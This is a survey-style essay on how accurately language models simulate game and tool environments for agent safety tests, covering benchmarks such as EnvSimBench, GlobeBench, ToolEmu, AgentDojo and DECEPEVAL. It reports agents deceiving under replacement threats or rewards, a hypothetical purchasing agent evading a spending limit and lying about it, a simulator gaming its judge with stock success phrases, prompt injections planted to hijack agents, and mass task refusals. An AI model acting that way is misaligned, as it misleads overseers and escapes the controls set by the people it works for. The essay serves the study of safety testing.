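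In Intra, code stores the facts that matter most to the plot, such as whether a door is locked. To unlock the first door, the model has to include a particular tag in its reply, and the game provides the instructions for this tag only while the player is in the room with the door. Most other outcomes add to the story without changing any stored facts. For example, the game has no real inventory, and Bicking found that a model too readily invents objects. Bicking offers no measurements and admits that players can easily manipulate the prompts, which matters less in a game where cheating affects only the player.

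STORY2GAME instead has the model write the rules. The model first writes a story and lists what must be true before each action (its preconditions) and what changes afterwards (its effects). It then turns these into code that runs the game. If a player tries something new, such as breaking a bucket, the model writes a rule for that too. It may add a hammer to the world because breaking the bucket requires one, and it may change an existing rule so that a broken bucket no longer holds water.

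Zhou and colleagues found that 93% to 97% of the actions in the original stories worked, depending on story length. Of the 90 new actions they tried, about 80% produced working code, and only about 60% did what a person would expect. In one example they describe, a rule for dropping a bag could label the bag "dropped" but leave it in the player's inventory, so that it followed the player from room to room. Such a rule would be consistent, since it would make the same mistake every time. In a safety test, a similar generated rule could record an order as cancelled without returning the money.

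### Holding to the facts for 100 turns

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how long language models can narrate a story without contradicting it. They turned 100 film synopses into game worlds, each with a ledger of initial facts, a list of plot steps and a set of commitments, such as a rule that a betrayal must come after an alliance. One model narrates, another plays a character who tries to upset the story, and a third checks each reply. A run ends at the first confirmed conflict, when the narrator has met all of the story's required goals, or after 100 turns.

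The benchmark doesn't let players change facts by asserting them. The checking model takes new facts only from the narrator's replies, and adds them to the ledger only if it finds no conflict. Suppose the narrator has established that the only key is inside a locked room, and the player insists on having taken it yesterday. If the narrator accepts this claim, the run ends. The narrator may block the player's action, but it must acknowledge the attempt and explain the outcome.

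GPT-5.2 did best of the six models, but only 42 of its 100 stories were still free of conflict after 20 turns. Contradicted facts were the most common problem, occurring in 40% of GPT-5.2's runs and 68% of Qwen3's, the highest rate of the six. Across all 600 runs, 3.5% reached the 100-turn limit. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what a narrator can do now.

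Survival is also an imperfect measure of consistency. DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted half as many turns as GPT-5.2 on average but got further through the plot, so GPT-5.2 may have avoided some contradictions by advancing the plot more slowly. The checking model was fairly reliable. Human experts reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed four.

Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that condenses earlier turns, somewhat like AI Dungeon's summaries. The share of runs with broken plot commitments fell from 26% to 4%, but the share with contradicted facts only fell from 60% to 59%. The narrator also ignored the player's actions in 38% of runs, up from 13%. The researchers suspect that the summaries lost the details of what players had done.

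A cooperative player helped more. With one, GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted 46 turns on average, compared with 22 against the hostile player. Contradicted facts still turned up in 56% of runs, but because those runs were longer, that is about one every 82 turns, less than half the rate with the hostile player (one every 37).

### The case for a looser world

Some designers think that fixed rules are the bigger problem. A conventional game might let a player heal someone with a medkit or a spell, but Góngora and colleagues also want players to be able to barter for a remedy, which a programmer is unlikely to have foreseen. PAYADOR doesn't need a rule for bartering because it models the outcome of an action, such as an item changing hands, instead of the action itself. One of the eight players noticed a window in the description of a kitchen and used it to get into the garden, bypassing the locked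 door the designers had intended as the obstacle.

Safety testers also have reason to want this freedom. An agent trying to get around a spending limit may think of a way the developers never considered, and if the environment returned only an error message, testers would not see what the agent was prepared to do.

Spendlove and Kline let a model apply the rules. In their prototype, a dungeon game, ordinary code handles movement and the inventory, while Llama 3.3 decides the fights. An enemy has a name and a written description but no coded combat abilities. The model describes each exchange of blows and rates the damage on a scale from none to fatal, which code converts into a loss of health. The results were mostly sensible. Strong enemies did more damage than weak ones, and a badly injured player fought worse than a healthy one, though no one had programmed either effect. But replacing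 a small knife with a dragon-slaying sword didn't have the expected effect.

The model also favoured the player, though nobody had instructed it to. In every scenario that Spendlove and Kline tried, the player did at least some damage and never suffered more than a medium amount, even against a strong enemy. The researchers see this as a design decision by the model, and it may be a good one in a game.

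In *Better Fiction via Retcon Planning*, Gwern disagrees with Dong and argues that these games fail because their hidden world becomes fixed too early. When the player wanders away from the intended plot, the model has to contradict itself, drift, or drag the player back. A good human game master avoids this by quietly changing the parts of the world that the players haven't seen. "Retcon" is short for retroactive continuity, a later change to a story's past.

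Gwern proposes that a game should do this at regular checkpoints. It would keep everything the player has seen, said, done or learned, and discard the rest. A model would invent several new explanations of the story so far, continue each into a possible plot, and pick the best. The game would then save a short summary of the world behind that plot, discard the plot itself and carry on. The new backstory could give meaning to a strange event that had seemed pointless. Gwern knows of no one who has tried this with language models.

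The two diagnoses are compatible because they concern different facts. Dong's player had already read that the bullets were gone, and Gwern would also keep that fixed. Gwern's proposal applies to facts the player doesn't yet know, and Gwern argues that even these should become harder to change once they have had visible consequences. For example, a mystery game can't keep changing the culprit after the player has examined the clues.

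### When a story can recover and a test can't

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a generated manager to approve six laptops, and the manager replies, "I'll have a look." The agent buys them anyway. Two days later the manager writes, "As I told accounts on Monday, this was fine." This works as fiction. It contradicts nothing the agent has read, so it would even satisfy Gwern's rule about keeping what the player has seen.

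The transcript is useless as a test result because no approval existed in the simulated world when the agent placed the order, and the narrator has now supplied one that dates from before the purchase. One tester could conclude that the agent had broken the policy, while another could conclude that the manager had agreed and the agent didn't know. A story that makes sense by the end is enough for a player, but a tester needs to know what was true, and what the agent had been told, when it acted.

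Some contradictions don't do this kind of damage. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, a character standing on a bridge turns up in a doorway without having moved. A similar slip about where the accountant was sitting wouldn't affect a verdict about spending, although it might make the agent suspicious.

A generated world can also distort a measurement without contradicting itself. If a model that plays a manager is as lenient as Spendlove and Kline's model was in combat, it will approve purchases that a real manager would refuse. Agents will then have fewer occasions to break the rule, so they will look better behaved than they are. No consistency check would catch this, because every approval would agree with the rest of the transcript.

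The errors may also affect some agents under test more than others. GPT-4o-mini contradicted its own facts about twice as often per turn when the player pushed against the story as when the player cooperated. An agent that argues with refusals and looks for loopholes is more like the first player, so its transcripts would probably contain more contradictions. If testers discarded every run that contained a contradiction, they would lose more of the runs in which agents pushed hardest against the rules, and the violation rate among the remaining runs would probably be too low.

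## How accurately can language models keep track of a world?

Most of the games in the last section had no answer key, so a person or another model had to judge whether the narrator had contradicted itself. Researchers can measure accuracy more exactly when a program already simulates the world. They run an action through the program, ask a language model to predict the result, and compare the two. This shows how well the model can replace T, the transition rule, as it must at every step of a fully generated environment.

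### The first measurements

The first figures of this kind come from *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, contains 76,369 transitions from 31 small text games about scientific or common-sense ideas, such as mixing paint or running a bath. Each transition consists of a game's state, an action and the state that follows.

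GPT-4 was tested on a sample of 2,954 transitions. For each one, it received the correct current state, the action and a description of the game's rules, and had to predict the next state. When the state changed, GPT-4 got the whole new state right at most 59.9% of the time. It was better at predicting the direct effects of an action (up to 77.1%) than what then happens in the world by itself (up to 49.7%). For example, turning on a tap directly changes the tap to on, and the cup in the sink then fills with water. GPT-4 was more likely to miss the second kind of change. It handled most on/off properties well, and its errors were concentrated in properties that need arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

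Four of the researchers also did the task by hand for the five games on which GPT-4 scored lowest. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4 on the same transitions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are mainly useful as a starting point and as the basis for an argument by Wang, Todd and colleagues.

### What small errors add up to

Suppose a simulator gets each step right with probability p and works from its own previous answer. If its errors are independent and nothing ever corrects them, the chance that the whole state is still right after n steps is:

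pⁿ

At GPT-4's accuracy of 59.9% per step, the chance that the world is still intact after ten steps is 0.6%. A simulator with 99% accuracy per step has about a 37% chance of an intact world after 100 steps. For a 90% chance, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time.

The formula is too pessimistic in two respects. It treats every step as equally hard, although many of an agent's actions only look something up, and it counts the world as lost after a single wrong field, even if nobody ever uses that field. But it could also be too optimistic, because a model that starts from a wrong state may make further mistakes more often. Wang, Todd and colleagues didn't measure this, since they gave GPT-4 the correct state before every prediction.

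Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured longer runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to simulate several text environments, and had seven other models attempt whole tasks inside the simulations. They then replayed the same actions in the original programs to see whether the tasks still succeeded.

In TextWorld, which generates simple text adventures, the trained simulator predicted only 70.6% of responses exactly. Even so, 92% of the replayed runs succeeded, compared with 99% when the agents played in the original program from the start. At 70.6% accuracy, the formula gives a success rate of just 3% for ten-step runs. The actual rate was higher partly because exact matching rejects correct descriptions that are worded differently, and because many errors did not affect the goal. The simulator did worse in WebShop, an imitation online shop with varied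 search results, where only 20% of replayed runs succeeded, compared with 30% of runs in the original program.

Measuring task success can miss errors in the simulated world, though. An agent can buy the right laptops even when the simulation no longer has a correct record of who approved them, and the result of a safety test may depend on that approval.

### The right reply and the wrong record

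Liu and colleagues designed EnvSimBench to score the reply and the stored state separately. The benchmark has 400 samples from 167 simulated tool environments, such as a fund-management system and a login service. For each sample, the model receives the complete current state, the agent's tool call and the tool's code, so it doesn't have to remember anything or guess any rules. It then writes the tool's reply and lists every change to the state.

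Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models. Feedback Match is the share of the model's replies that exactly match the program's. For Config Match, code applies the model's listed changes to the old state and checks whether the result exactly matches the program's new state.

Config Match was between 97% and 100% in every group of samples where the state should have stayed the same, but between 10% and 23%, depending on the model, where it should have changed. The models were often much better at writing the reply than at updating the state. GLM-5, for instance, wrote the correct reply for 82% of the state-changing calls but got the new state right for only 21%.

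Liu and colleagues examined failed updates that should have made three or more changes in four of the models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5). Between 50% and 64% of these failures came with a fully correct reply. In the laptop example, such a simulator would confirm an order for 7,200 euros but fail to add it to the day's spending. Neither the agent nor a tester reading the transcript could detect the error from the confirmation. It would become visible only if something later depended on the total, such as a check on the next order.

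Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 had fewer of these silent failures, mainly because they tended to omit the structured wrapper that the program puts around the message, which made their replies fail the exact comparison. An agent would be unlikely to infer from a missing wrapper that the balance was wrong.

Some of the errors are strange. In one sample, an agent submitted three valid wildlife observations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for having invalid latitudes, such as 38.75, which is valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates sent within a minute of each other, although their timestamps were more than 11 days apart. In another sample, the state showed a task as "in progress", and DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already completed.

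An invented refusal could be especially misleading in a safety test. If a simulated bank tool refused a legitimate payment, the agent might try another way to make it, and a tester could mistake this for an attempt to evade a real control.

### How much of this is harsh marking?

EnvSimBench's exact comparison fails some answers that most people would accept. One tool call checks a one-time login code and updates five fields, including the time of the check. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five fields but wrote a time about 34 seconds off, so its answer counted as a failure. No model could have known the exact time, because the program reads it from the clock when it runs.

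Values of this kind occur in 23% to 28% of the failed updates with three or more changes. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 updates of this size right, or 19%. Counting every failure that involved such a value as a success would raise its score to about 42%. That is too generous, because many of those answers contained other mistakes, but even then more than half of these updates would be wrong.

Among failed updates that should have created a new entry, such as a log record, the models left the entry out in 68% to 79% of cases. These omissions matter because testers often rely on such entries to reconstruct what an agent did.

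The original test grouped samples by number of changes, and some groups had as few as four samples. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12. The table shows the range across the seven models for some of these numbers of changes.

| Changes the action should make | Share of new states exactly right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
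| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 4 | 11–19% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

The rise at seven changes suggests that the number of changes doesn't fully explain the results. In the original test, Liu and colleagues found that models could handle many changes if the changes all followed one pattern. For example, all six models in their analysis correctly blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Ordering six laptops, however, might require four different changes: reducing the balance, creating an order, raising the day's total and adding a log entry.

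The main test ran the models without extended reasoning before each answer. Turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek-V3.2's Config Match on state-changing calls from 10% to 19%, but no other model gained more than about two percentage points, and the best score was 24.7%. Scores are probably limited partly by clock times and similar values, which a model can't work out by reasoning.

### Newer models and longer histories

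EnvSimBench has no results for models released since the middle of 2026. In *GlobeBench*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,632 tasks from areas such as business software, coding and games. The researchers work at Patronus AI, which builds its own simulator model. In each task, the model receives the history of a run and the agent's latest action, and has to predict the program's response. It has to work out the current state from that history, as a model does in a fully generated environment.

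GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks (49.6%), followed by Grok 4.6 (28.1%). Averaged over all 20 models, the success rate was 43.5% when the action changed nothing, about 27% when it changed only things named in the action, and 5.1% when it also changed things that weren't named. The 43.5% isn't directly comparable with EnvSimBench's near-perfect scores for actions that change nothing, because a model passes Config Match on such an action by leaving the record alone, whereas in GlobeBench it must also report the correct contents.

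One failure closely resembles the laptop example. An agent in a game tried to craft another item after earlier turns had used up a crafting quota. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the attempt would succeed, but the game rejected it because of the quota, which the game had set eleven turns earlier. A model simulating a purchasing system could overlook a daily spending limit in the same way.

GPT-6 Astra did best on long tasks with hidden facts, though it failed 20 of the 76. In one of them, a formula near the start determines how much each person's vote counts, based on a number that changes 49 times over 720 turns and never appears in the text. GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262 and then applied every rule correctly to that wrong number, so a checker looking only for contradictions within its answer would have found none.

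The 5.1% figure calls for some caution because nearly all the tasks behind it are long artificial audits, and a single wrong value anywhere in the answer counts as failure. When Saban and colleagues compared tasks built from the same template, they found no clear effect of the distance to the relevant fact, although few tasks allowed this comparison. They also tested only one prediction per history, so GlobeBench can't measure how a simulator's own errors build up over a run.

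The benchmark counts refusals as failures, which also distorts the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 675 tasks, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks. It solved 26% of all tasks but about 45% of those it answered. The 45% figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's score, because the refused tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest. Refusals are also a practical problem for anyone who wants a model to simulate a company network during a safety test.

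Neither benchmark includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. But GPT-6 Astra's large lead shows that models are getting better at keeping track of a world, and figures for models from early 2026 probably understate what the best simulators can do now.

### A simulator that rarely invents facts

*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026), from a team at PayPal, reports much better results. To test customer-service agents without coding a database, the team wrote 208 scenarios, each with a customer's goal, the facts about the customer and the account, and the final state that a successful agent should reach.

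One language model plays the customer and others play the tools. After each tool call, another model, the state tracker, reads the whole conversation so far and writes out what the database would now contain. Chuang and colleagues call this the proxy state. The simulated tools base their next replies on it, and at the end a judging model compares it with the expected final state.

A simulated tool made something up in 1.33% of conversations. The rate rose to 3.61% when GPT-4o, a weaker model, was the state tracker. Three people also checked 50 of the tracker's updates, each made just after a tool call, and by majority vote judged 92% of them correct. With a sample this small, the true share of correct updates could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%.

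The two teams measured different things under different conditions, which could explain why language models got over 90% of updates right here and under 25% in EnvSimBench.

| | Liu and colleagues | Chuang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 10–23% of state-changing calls correct | Invented details in 1.33% of conversations |
| What counts as an error | Any difference from the program's new state | A detail that neither the scenario's facts nor the agent's request supports |
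| Unit counted | One tool call | One conversation |
| Who decides | Code that compares the states exactly | A language model |
| State to track | Everything the program stores, including logs and clock times | The facts relevant to one customer's goal |

The definition of an error probably matters most. A simulator that omits a log entry fails in EnvSimBench, even though it hasn't invented anything. If an account starts with 10,000 euros and the tool still reports 10,000 after the agent has spent 7,200, the figure is wrong. But it appears in the scenario's facts, so a judge applying PayPal's definition literally might accept it.

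PayPal's result, on the other hand, is more impressive because it is measured by whole conversations, and one invented detail is enough to flag a conversation, however many tool calls it contains.

The 92% figure is closer to what EnvSimBench measures, since it concerns individual updates. But people judged those updates, and they could accept an answer that differed from a database record in irrelevant ways. Some of the 50 tool calls may also have been simple lookups that changed nothing, and EnvSimBench's models also handled such lookups almost perfectly. The tracker also had fewer facts to keep track of.

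Accuracy also depends on how completely the scenario specifies the facts. As Chuang and colleagues randomly removed more facts about the account, the simulated tools made things up at a steadily higher rate. Gaps are harder to avoid in a safety test, because an agent looking for a way around a rule may ask about things that no scenario writer thought of.

One assumption behind pⁿ also doesn't apply to the tracker. Since it rereads the whole conversation instead of updating its previous answer, it can get one update wrong and the next one right. An error can still have lasting effects, because a simulated tool may already have used the wrong state to give the agent false information, and that reply stays in the conversation.

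The judging model also added some uncertainty. On 50 conversations, it and two human experts all agreed 94.7% of the time about invented tool details, but only 82.7% of the time about whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal. That may be good enough for ranking agents by how often they help customers, but a tester needs to be surer about each case before concluding that a model broke a spending rule.

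### Training a model to simulate

Most of these simulators are general-purpose models given instructions and perhaps a few examples. Training a model specifically to simulate can help a lot. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, the large gap between instructed and trained simulators is among the most consistent findings in the field.

In ALFWorld, a text version of household tasks, the small model that Li, Wang and colleagues trained predicted 99.9% of the environment's responses exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, predicted 77% when given three examples. But the small model had learned from 40,000 recorded runs of ALFWorld, and someone building a new test world won't have such recordings unless the world already exists in some other form.

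A model's overall accuracy can also hide poor accuracy where it matters most, on transitions that change the state. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the ByteSized32 games, first on worked answers from a stronger model and then through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded correct predictions. The model got 63.2% right overall, close to the 64.8% they list for GPT-4. When the state changed, it got only 33.8% right, compared with GPT-4's 51.6%, but it did better than GPT-4 when the state stayed the same.

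Liu and colleagues found a similar limit. Their trained 4-billion-parameter model had the highest overall Config Match on EnvSimBench, 45.3%, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models in the main test. It was right 80% of the time when there was a single change. When there were five, it was right 2% of the time, no better than the other models.

In the largest effort of this kind, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained two simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions with command lines, web pages, phone apps and other environments. On the team's own benchmark, the larger simulator scored 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. These scores are average ratings from a judging model that sees the real response, not the share of correct answers.

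The team's marking scheme handles clock times sensibly. It requires an exact match for content that follows from earlier events, such as the text of a file the agent has written, but accepts any plausible value for a timestamp or process number. A fairer version of Config Match could make the same distinction.

During training, though, the simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score from the judge without making its predictions more accurate. The Qwen Team countered this by basing part of the reward on checks by code and by giving no credit for such phrases where an exact match was required. Without those measures, training would have rewarded convincing confirmations paired with wrong states, the same combination that EnvSimBench exposed.

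Saban and colleagues also tested the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model on GlobeBench, where it solved 14.5% of the tasks and ranked 15th out of 20. They didn't test the model it was trained from, so the result doesn't show whether the training helped. But it suggests that a specialised simulator can't simply replace a stronger general model in a new environment.

### Letting a model write the rules instead

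A language model can also write a program that simulates the world, so that it doesn't have to work out each result itself. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *MCP-Persona* for apps such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace app with chats and calendars. They set up test accounts and called the real tools with valid requests and with requests that a model had deliberately made faulty. A language model then used the recorded responses to write Python code that imitates each tool and saves changes between calls.

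The researchers tested the simulated tools on 50 recorded calls to Lark, half of which had succeeded, giving them the same starting state as the real tools. The code matched Lark on whether the call should succeed in 94% of cases. A version based only on Lark's documentation matched in 58% of cases, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones.

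This was a small test of one app. It compared success, failure and the wording of responses but didn't check every stored fact afterwards, so the 94% isn't comparable with Config Match. But it shows that a coded world can be perfectly consistent and still differ from the software it imitates.

Such differences are often harmless in a test of whether an agent respects a spending limit. The company is fictional, so its purchasing system can have any rules the designers choose, as long as the agent can find out what they are. The differences matter more when the code rejects things that any real system would allow. If the code refused half of an agent's valid payments, the agent would have good reason to look for a workaround, and the test would then measure how it copes with broken software.

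## What does coded state add to a safety test, and what does it cost?

A safety test has to establish only whether an agent did something harmful, which is easier than simulating a whole workplace correctly. A language model that simulates the agent's tools might therefore expose a reckless agent even if it gets many database updates wrong. Developers have built safety tests with tools simulated by a language model and with tools written in code, and the two kinds differ in what they can detect and how much work they take.

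### A language model playing 36 toolkits

ToolEmu (2023) pioneered safety testing with simulated tools. According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4 simulated 36 toolkits containing 311 tools, across 144 test cases. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) used ToolEmu to study whether agents know when to stop. It explains that the user in each case means no harm but leaves out something important. A careful agent would notice the gap instead of guessing. The toolkits include a bank account, patient records, a smart lock and a traffic control system, so a wrong guess could cost money or injure someone.

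ToolEmu's developers didn't need to build or connect to any of these systems. Li and colleagues estimate that an evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox.

Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be real risks. The other 31.2% were false alarms. Li and colleagues call this share a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of safe runs flagged as failures, which could be much lower. The safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, and if reviewers had rejected 31.2% of those failures too, its failure rate would fall to about 16%.

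The 68.8% also leaves out failures that ToolEmu missed. For example, a simulated bank might wrongly refuse a reckless payment, which would make the agent look safer than it was. ToolEmu is therefore better for finding possible failures for people to check than for measuring how often an agent fails.

### Comparing the database before and after

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plants instructions in emails and web pages to hijack an agent. These prompt injections could also fool a model simulating the email server or a model judging the run, which was another reason to avoid simulated tools.

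AgentDojo stores inboxes, calendars and bank accounts as Python objects, and its tools are functions that read or change them. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with various attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. For each task, one function checks whether the agent did what the user wanted, using the agent's answer and the state before and after the run. Another function checks whether the attacker succeeded. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants money sent elsewhere, this function can look for a transfer to the attacker's account.

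Scoring safety and task completion separately helps testers distinguish a safe agent from an incapable one. Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 safety benchmarks measured only safety, so an agent that did nothing could pass.

τ-bench, the customer-service test, uses final-state scoring. Yao and colleagues give an agent full marks if the database at the end exactly matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required facts. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money. The only correct change to the database is the return of the bottle, and the agent must also mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

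This lets the conversation vary without affecting the score, but the tasks need careful preparation. A vague instruction could make several outcomes reasonable, so Yao and colleagues repeatedly ran the tasks and reworded the instructions until they were confident that each task had only one correct outcome.

Final-state scoring misses behavior that doesn't change the final state, such as an agent's failure to ask the customer for confirmation. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which builds harder tests of this kind, notes that τ-bench supports extra checks on actions and communication but leaves them out of the main score in most tasks. A check of the final balance would also miss a purchasing agent that moved 3,000 euros out of the company account on Monday and returned it on Friday.

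### Milestones and minefields

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Apple, scores the whole run. It has 1,032 scenarios involving phone functions such as messages, reminders and settings, and it keeps a snapshot of the world state at each turn.

Milestones are events that should happen. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message but mobile service is off. The agent must turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, then call the messaging tool. Finally, the message database must contain the right number and roughly the right text. The software scores how closely each turn matches each milestone, from 0 to 1, and finds the best overall match that follows the required order.

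Minefields are events that must not happen. If M₊ is the average match with the milestones and M₋ is the match with the minefields, then:

score = M₊ if M₋ = 0, and otherwise 0

In one scenario, the agent cannot find out the current time, so it should never call the tool that calculates the difference between two times. GPT-4 made up the current time and called the tool, which reduced its score to zero.

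A minefield for the laptop purchase could be any moment when the day's orders from one supplier exceed 5,000 euros without an approval on record. This would catch both the single order for six laptops and the two orders for three laptops each. The agent couldn't erase the violation by cancelling an order or getting approval afterwards. But testers have to think of each forbidden event in advance. If the agent persuaded a colleague to place the second order with another supplier, this minefield wouldn't catch it.

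Scoring from coded state also doesn't prevent mistakes by simulated people. GPT-4o plays the user in ToolSandbox, and when it was given only the user's goal, it made something up in 12.4% of conversations. When Lu and colleagues also told it what the user did and didn't know and gave it example conversations, the rate fell to about 7%. Including failures to follow instructions, the simulated user's error rate was still about 8% of runs. A simulated manager with a similar error rate could grant an approval that the test designer didn't intend, and the code would record it.

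### Attempts and lies

An agent can also break a rule without changing anything if the software blocks the action. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models on 1,500 scenarios in a coded world of financial transactions. One version of the world blocked forbidden transactions and the other let them through, so Yu could count attempted and completed violations separately. Both models followed the rules perfectly when they could only reply in text, but broke them in up to 85% of cases when they had tools.

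This is strong evidence for giving agents tools in a safety test, but a model could have simulated those tools. The transcript records the agent's tool calls in either design. A coded world adds certainty about the circumstances of each call. For example, whether an order for 3,600 euros breaks the rule depends on what else the agent bought that day and whether anyone approved it.

Lies are harder to detect from the database. Suppose the purchasing agent places both orders and then tells the accountant that it bought only three laptops. The database would be the same if the agent had told the truth, so the lie appears only in its message.

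*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines deception as pursuing a goal by misrepresenting the situation, so that the agent's words or actions conflict with the information it has or with the actual state of the environment. An agent that claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file doesn't exist meets this definition. Claude Fable 5, a language model, compares the agent's words and actions with the known facts. On a sample of 100 cases, its verdicts matched the combined judgement of five people 97% of the time. Most disagreements were about information the agent had left out.

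The benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both versions of a task have the same facts, tools and any staged tool failures, but one adds an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement or a reward for good results. In long tasks, GPT 5.6-Sol deceived 1.5% of the time without an inducement and 47.8% with one. If a model had invented the tool results each time, some of that difference might have come from changes in the simulated world.

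A test can check both records and words. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) did this with agents using real software in isolated containers. Its coded checks and judging model rarely disagreed, but when they did, the judge had passed a run in which the code found an unsafe change, such as a leaked document. *AgentS4D* (2026), a test of office agents, looks for danger signs in the agent's messages, tool calls, files and workspace state, and in receipts from the services it used. It marks a run as unsafe if it finds a single sign.

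### Who writes all that code?

Someone has to build the coded world before a test can run. AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, has about 60,000 lines of code for the apps and another 40,000 for the tasks and checks. *ScaleWoB* (2026) points out that AppWorld and τ-bench are hand-built and cover only a few fields. According to *SpecOps* (2026), designing AgentCompany, a simulated software company, took more than 3,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

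Language models have made this much cheaper. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 simulated apps and services for training agents. Each had a database, with an average of 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. They cost about $57 per hundred. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), which generates imitation apps with graphical interfaces, produced 1,118 environments for $302.

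Quality is the main problem. When two language models reviewed 100 worlds from *Agent World Model*, one found bugs in 74% and the other in 83%. Between 11.5% and 14% of the tasks were impossible to complete. In *GUI-GENESIS*, about 17% of the environments failed the system's own checks. Stronger coding models have come out since, so these rates are probably lower now.

Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs, such as missing or out-of-range values. These bugs may matter little when an agent is booking a restaurant, but an agent looking for a way around a spending limit is more likely to try such inputs. If the tool accepted an order for minus two laptops and credited the company's account, testers might have trouble telling whether the agent had committed deliberate fraud or made a mistake.

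Bugs also affect scoring. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding agents during training: a judging model that read the transcript, code that checked the database and the final answer, and a judging model that also received the results of the code's checks. Across three model sizes and four measurements of each, the combined method came first or tied for first in all 12 comparisons. The code alone did better than the judge alone in only four, and the researchers suggest that the code was marking good runs as failures when the world malfunctioned. A safety tester using a faulty coded world could make the same mistake, although the study compared training rewards rather than safety verdicts.

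Generated worlds are cheap to set up but cost more to run than coded ones. In Trace2Env, a model proposes each change and a program checks it. Long and colleagues report that each simulated record costs 3 to 68 cents and takes 18 to 49 seconds, depending on the model and environment. Once built, a coded world costs almost nothing to run, so the savings grow each time a test is repeated.

Some things are impractical to code. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which trained models to simulate environments, gives search engines as an example. Coded worlds can also be too tidy. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates safety scenarios automatically, acknowledges that its controlled environments can't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real workplaces.

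Real software has the opposite drawback, because agents may get stuck before the safety test begins. In *OpenAgentSafety*, 35% to 49% of tasks failed before the agent reached a point where it could act unsafely, usually because of problems with websites, logins or tools. Each of these failures used up a run without testing the agent's safety, though newer agents should get further.

### The comparison that would settle it

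The best way to measure what coded state adds would be to run the same safety cases with the same agents in both a generated world and an executed one. The closest published comparisons all change at least one other variable.

Li and colleagues argue that less realistic environments make agents look safer. They contrast ToolEmu's 23.9% failure rate with unsafe rates of 50% to 86% in *OpenAgentSafety*. But much of that gap could come from other differences between the tests. The tasks and agents were different, ToolEmu's figure is for its safest agent, and the *OpenAgentSafety* rates leave out runs that never reached a dangerous point.

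*Breaking Agents* (2024), a study of agent malfunctions, used both simulated tools and two working agents, but with different tasks for each. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) had the same evaluation objective in two independently built environments, one with some mocked tools and the other with some live ones. The environments also differed in their limits on run length and in how the agent could contact the user, so a difference in results couldn't be attributed to the tools alone.

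In the cleanest comparison, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained agents on the same tasks and tools in two kinds of world, one run by code and the other simulated by GPT-5. They tested three sizes of model on three outside benchmarks. Agents trained in the coded worlds scored higher overall in all nine comparisons, by between about half a point and 13 points. This suggests that GPT-5's errors made its worlds worse for learning, but it doesn't show how often such errors would change a safety verdict.

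### Making up the tools during the test

Safety researchers often want to try an idea quickly, before anyone has built a test environment for it. Anthropic's open-source program Petri is designed for this. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, describing the situation to explore. An AI auditor then makes a plan and starts a conversation with the target model. The auditor can write the target's initial instructions, send messages as the user, and create tools. When the target calls one of these tools, the auditor makes up the result.

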